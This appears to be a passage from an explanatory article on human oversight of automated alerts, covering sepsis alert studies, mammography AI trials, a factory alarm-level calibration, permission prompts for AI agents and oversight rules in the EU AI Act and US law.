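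According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, the most common alerts in practice are pop-ups that staff have to acknowledge. Hospitals also show predictions as scores on a dashboard, rank high-risk patients in a list, or page a team. Some sepsis alerts link to a set of orders that a clinician can launch by ticking a box, which makes the alert almost an instruction.

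The best-known result in favour of sepsis alerts comes from a system called TREWS. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment for other differences between patients. But clinicians weren't randomly assigned to confirm quickly or slowly, and quick confirmation may be more common on well-staffed wards or for patients with obvious symptoms. Every patient in the comparison had sepsis, so it can't show whether clinicians rejected false alerts.

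Live alerts also make it hard to tell whether staff or the score detected a problem first. Wong and colleagues studied the Epic score at four health systems. Among the septic patients it caught, the score crossed the threshold before staff first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, with a median lead that ranged from 1.4 hours at one system to 7.1 hours at another. Those hours may not all be time gained, because staff were receiving the alerts and some of the orders may have been responses to them.

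### When staff mute an alert

To reduce interruptions, many hospitals let staff mute an alert for a set time. Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting with scores that the Epic model had computed but staff had not seen. They muted each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one. The model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

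The researchers' explanation is that patients who develop sepsis often set off a false alert early in their stay, and muting it hides later alerts that would have been useful. Among patients the model caught, the median time from alert to sepsis was two hours, so an eight-hour mute can cover the whole period in which a warning would help.

To a supervisor, a muted alert looks the same as a low score. Suppose the nurse in the first example mutes the alert at 2 pm, when the patient's score is 31. If the score climbs to 70 by 5 pm, the nurse's screen will not change. A displayed score or trend would still show the rise to anyone who looked.

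Allendoerfer and colleagues proposed a snooze function for air traffic control, in which a muted alert comes back automatically if further conditions are met. This might work in hospitals too. A hospital could mute an alert until the score has risen by, for example, ten points, though it would have to choose and test that number.

### Why an override rate doesn't show whether people catch errors

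Hospitals can easily count how often staff dismiss alerts, but a high rate may look like either carelessness or good judgement. Some dismissal is inevitable. Ruskin and colleagues cite a study that recorded 8,975 alarms during 25 heart operations, or about 1.2 a minute.

On the invented ward, 40 of the 135 alerts were true and 95 were false. Suppose the nurses dismiss 95 alerts, an override rate of 70%. The rate would be the same in all of these cases:

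| How nurses choose which alerts to dismiss | False alerts dismissed (of 95) | True alerts dismissed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| They recognise every false alert | 95 | 0 |
| They dismiss alerts at random | 67 | 28 |
| They dismiss every true alert | 55 | 40 |

An override rate is informative only if the hospital also finds out which alerts were true. Even then, it leaves out the 10 septic patients who never set off an alert, because there was nothing to override.

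It can also be hard to establish whether an alert was correct. If a nurse responds to an alert with early antibiotics and the patient stays well, the alert may have been false, or the treatment may have worked. The air traffic study had a similar difficulty, because the radar track looks the same whether a controller prevented a conflict or none was going to happen.

### Mammography software

Breast screening is one of the few fields with randomised trials of AI in daily use. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, software can help radiologists mainly by marking suspicious areas on the image or by sorting examinations by risk. Early prompts marked suspicious areas, while recent trials have relied more on risk scores.

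European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. In Sweden's MASAI trial, the number of readers depended on a score from 1 to 10 that software gave each examination. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the radiologists also had the software's decision support while they read.

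*Augmentation or erosion?* reports an interim analysis of 80,033 women, with 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. In later results, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI.

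Radiologists found more cancers with no change in the false-positive rate, which suggests that the combination of radiologist and software had become more sensitive in the signal detection sense. If radiologists had only lowered their criterion for calling a woman back, false positives should have risen too.

The trial's best evidence on missed errors comes from interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. If radiologists trusted low scores too much, these cancers should have been more common with AI. They were 12% less common, although the difference was not statistically significant.

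The software gives some cancers low scores. *Performance across different versions* reports that only 45% of interval cancers had received the top score from the version used in MASAI. Under the trial's rule, a single radiologist would have read the mammograms for the other 55%. A newer version gave the top score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening (93.5%, up from 87.1%), but to no more of the interval cancers.

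Many interval cancers are invisible at screening, and no display could help a radiologist find those. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 interval cancers, knowing that cancer had developed. The software had given 19 of them a low score, from 1 to 7, and the radiologists judged 12 of those 19 images to be normal. The other seven showed some visible sign of cancer, so a more suspicious reader might have overruled the software.

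*AI software as a third reader* describes a second Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set threshold, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had seen a problem. This arrangement performed better than conventional reading.

This resembles laboratory designs in which people judge first and see the AI's output afterwards. The score can't discourage a radiologist from searching the image, because she hasn't seen the score when she first reads it. But this procedure saves no reading time at the first stage, whereas the one in MASAI nearly halved the reading workload. Neither study compared a risk score with a binary alert, or counted how often radiologists overruled the software when it was wrong.

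### A factory that measured what its alarm levels meant

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *From Alarms to Probabilities* that a higher alarm level at a refrigerator compressor factory did not mean a fault was more likely.

The factory records each compressor's vibration once before it leaves the line, and four detectors check the recording. In ten days of production in June 2026, the system raised an alarm for 4,087 of 46,023 units. Staff could not inspect all of the flagged units closely, so a rule sorted the alarms into high, medium and low risk, mainly by how strongly the detectors responded and how many agreed.

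To test the rule, a trained reviewer listened to recordings of 1,161 units, including some that had set off no alarm. The reviewer found a problem in 25% of the high-risk units, 14% of the medium-risk ones and 26% of the low-risk ones. Inspecting the high-risk units first would therefore have been no better than inspecting the low-risk ones first.

The cause was correlated errors, which theory had also identified as a problem for a person paired with an AI. Two of the detectors responded to the same harmless bursts of noise, so their agreement was not independent evidence. When both fired, the unit was faulty 21% of the time. A third detector, which looked for periodic noise, was right 40% of the time by itself.

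But the reviewer also made mistakes, which Feng and colleagues measured with 50 difficult recordings, half of them from units with a planted fault. In the 40 cases the reviewer could decide on, the reviewer caught 19 of 21 faulty units but cleared only 8 of 19 sound ones.

The team then corrected the review results with a standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

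For example, if a reviewer catches 90% of faults, wrongly rejects 10% of sound units and reports faults in 26% of a batch, the true share of faulty units is (0.26 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 20%. The correction depends on accurate error rates. The reviewer wrongly rejected 58% of sound units on the difficult recordings. Applying that rate to every group would give negative numbers of faults, so the team had to assume that the reviewer did better on easier recordings.

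With the corrected results, the team rewrote the rule and put it into use.

| Level | Faulty under the old rule, before correction | Faulty under the new rule, estimated | Most units allowed at this level or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25% | 67% | 1% of production |
| Medium | 14% | 27% | 3% of production |
| Low | 26% | 17% | 9% of production |

An inspector can now take a high alarm as a good reason to pull a unit off the line. The exact percentages are uncertain, and Feng and colleagues do not show that inspectors made better decisions with the new levels. Other organisations can use their method to check whether their own levels are informative.

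The new levels don't help people find problems in units without an alarm. The team estimated that 4% to 10% of those units also had a problem, counting recordings too poor to use. At those rates, ten days of production would include about 1,000 problem units with an alarm and 1,700 to 4,200 without one. The factory knows about its misses only because someone reviewed a sample of units without alarms.

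### Planted errors and permission prompts

The planted faults gave the factory a set of cases with known answers, which most workplaces lack. Other organisations could use the same method where a planted error would do no harm. For example, a hospital could insert old, anonymised cases into a radiologist's reading list.

AI agents that run commands on a user's computer often ask for permission before they act, and a developer can easily count how often users agree. Like a hospital's override rate, this approval rate doesn't measure whether people catch the harmful cases. Suppose users approve 95% of 1,000 requests, and 20 of the 1,000 would do damage. The 50 refusals could include all 20 if users are careful, but would include only about one if users refuse at random.

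A high approval rate can show that most prompts interrupt people over harmless actions, which is a reason to prompt less often, but it doesn't show whether users read the prompts. Developers could test that by adding a few requests that look damaging but do nothing, and counting how many users refuse them.

### What the rules require supervisors to see

Regulators have begun to set requirements for human oversight, though they don't choose between alerts and scores. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and override it. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In the United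 States, a 2016 law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks developers in its guidance to describe the data and logic behind a recommendation, but a description of a model's logic differs from evidence about the patient. The fact-checkers at Google DeepMind caught fewer errors when they saw the AI's reasoning and verdict as well as the evidence.
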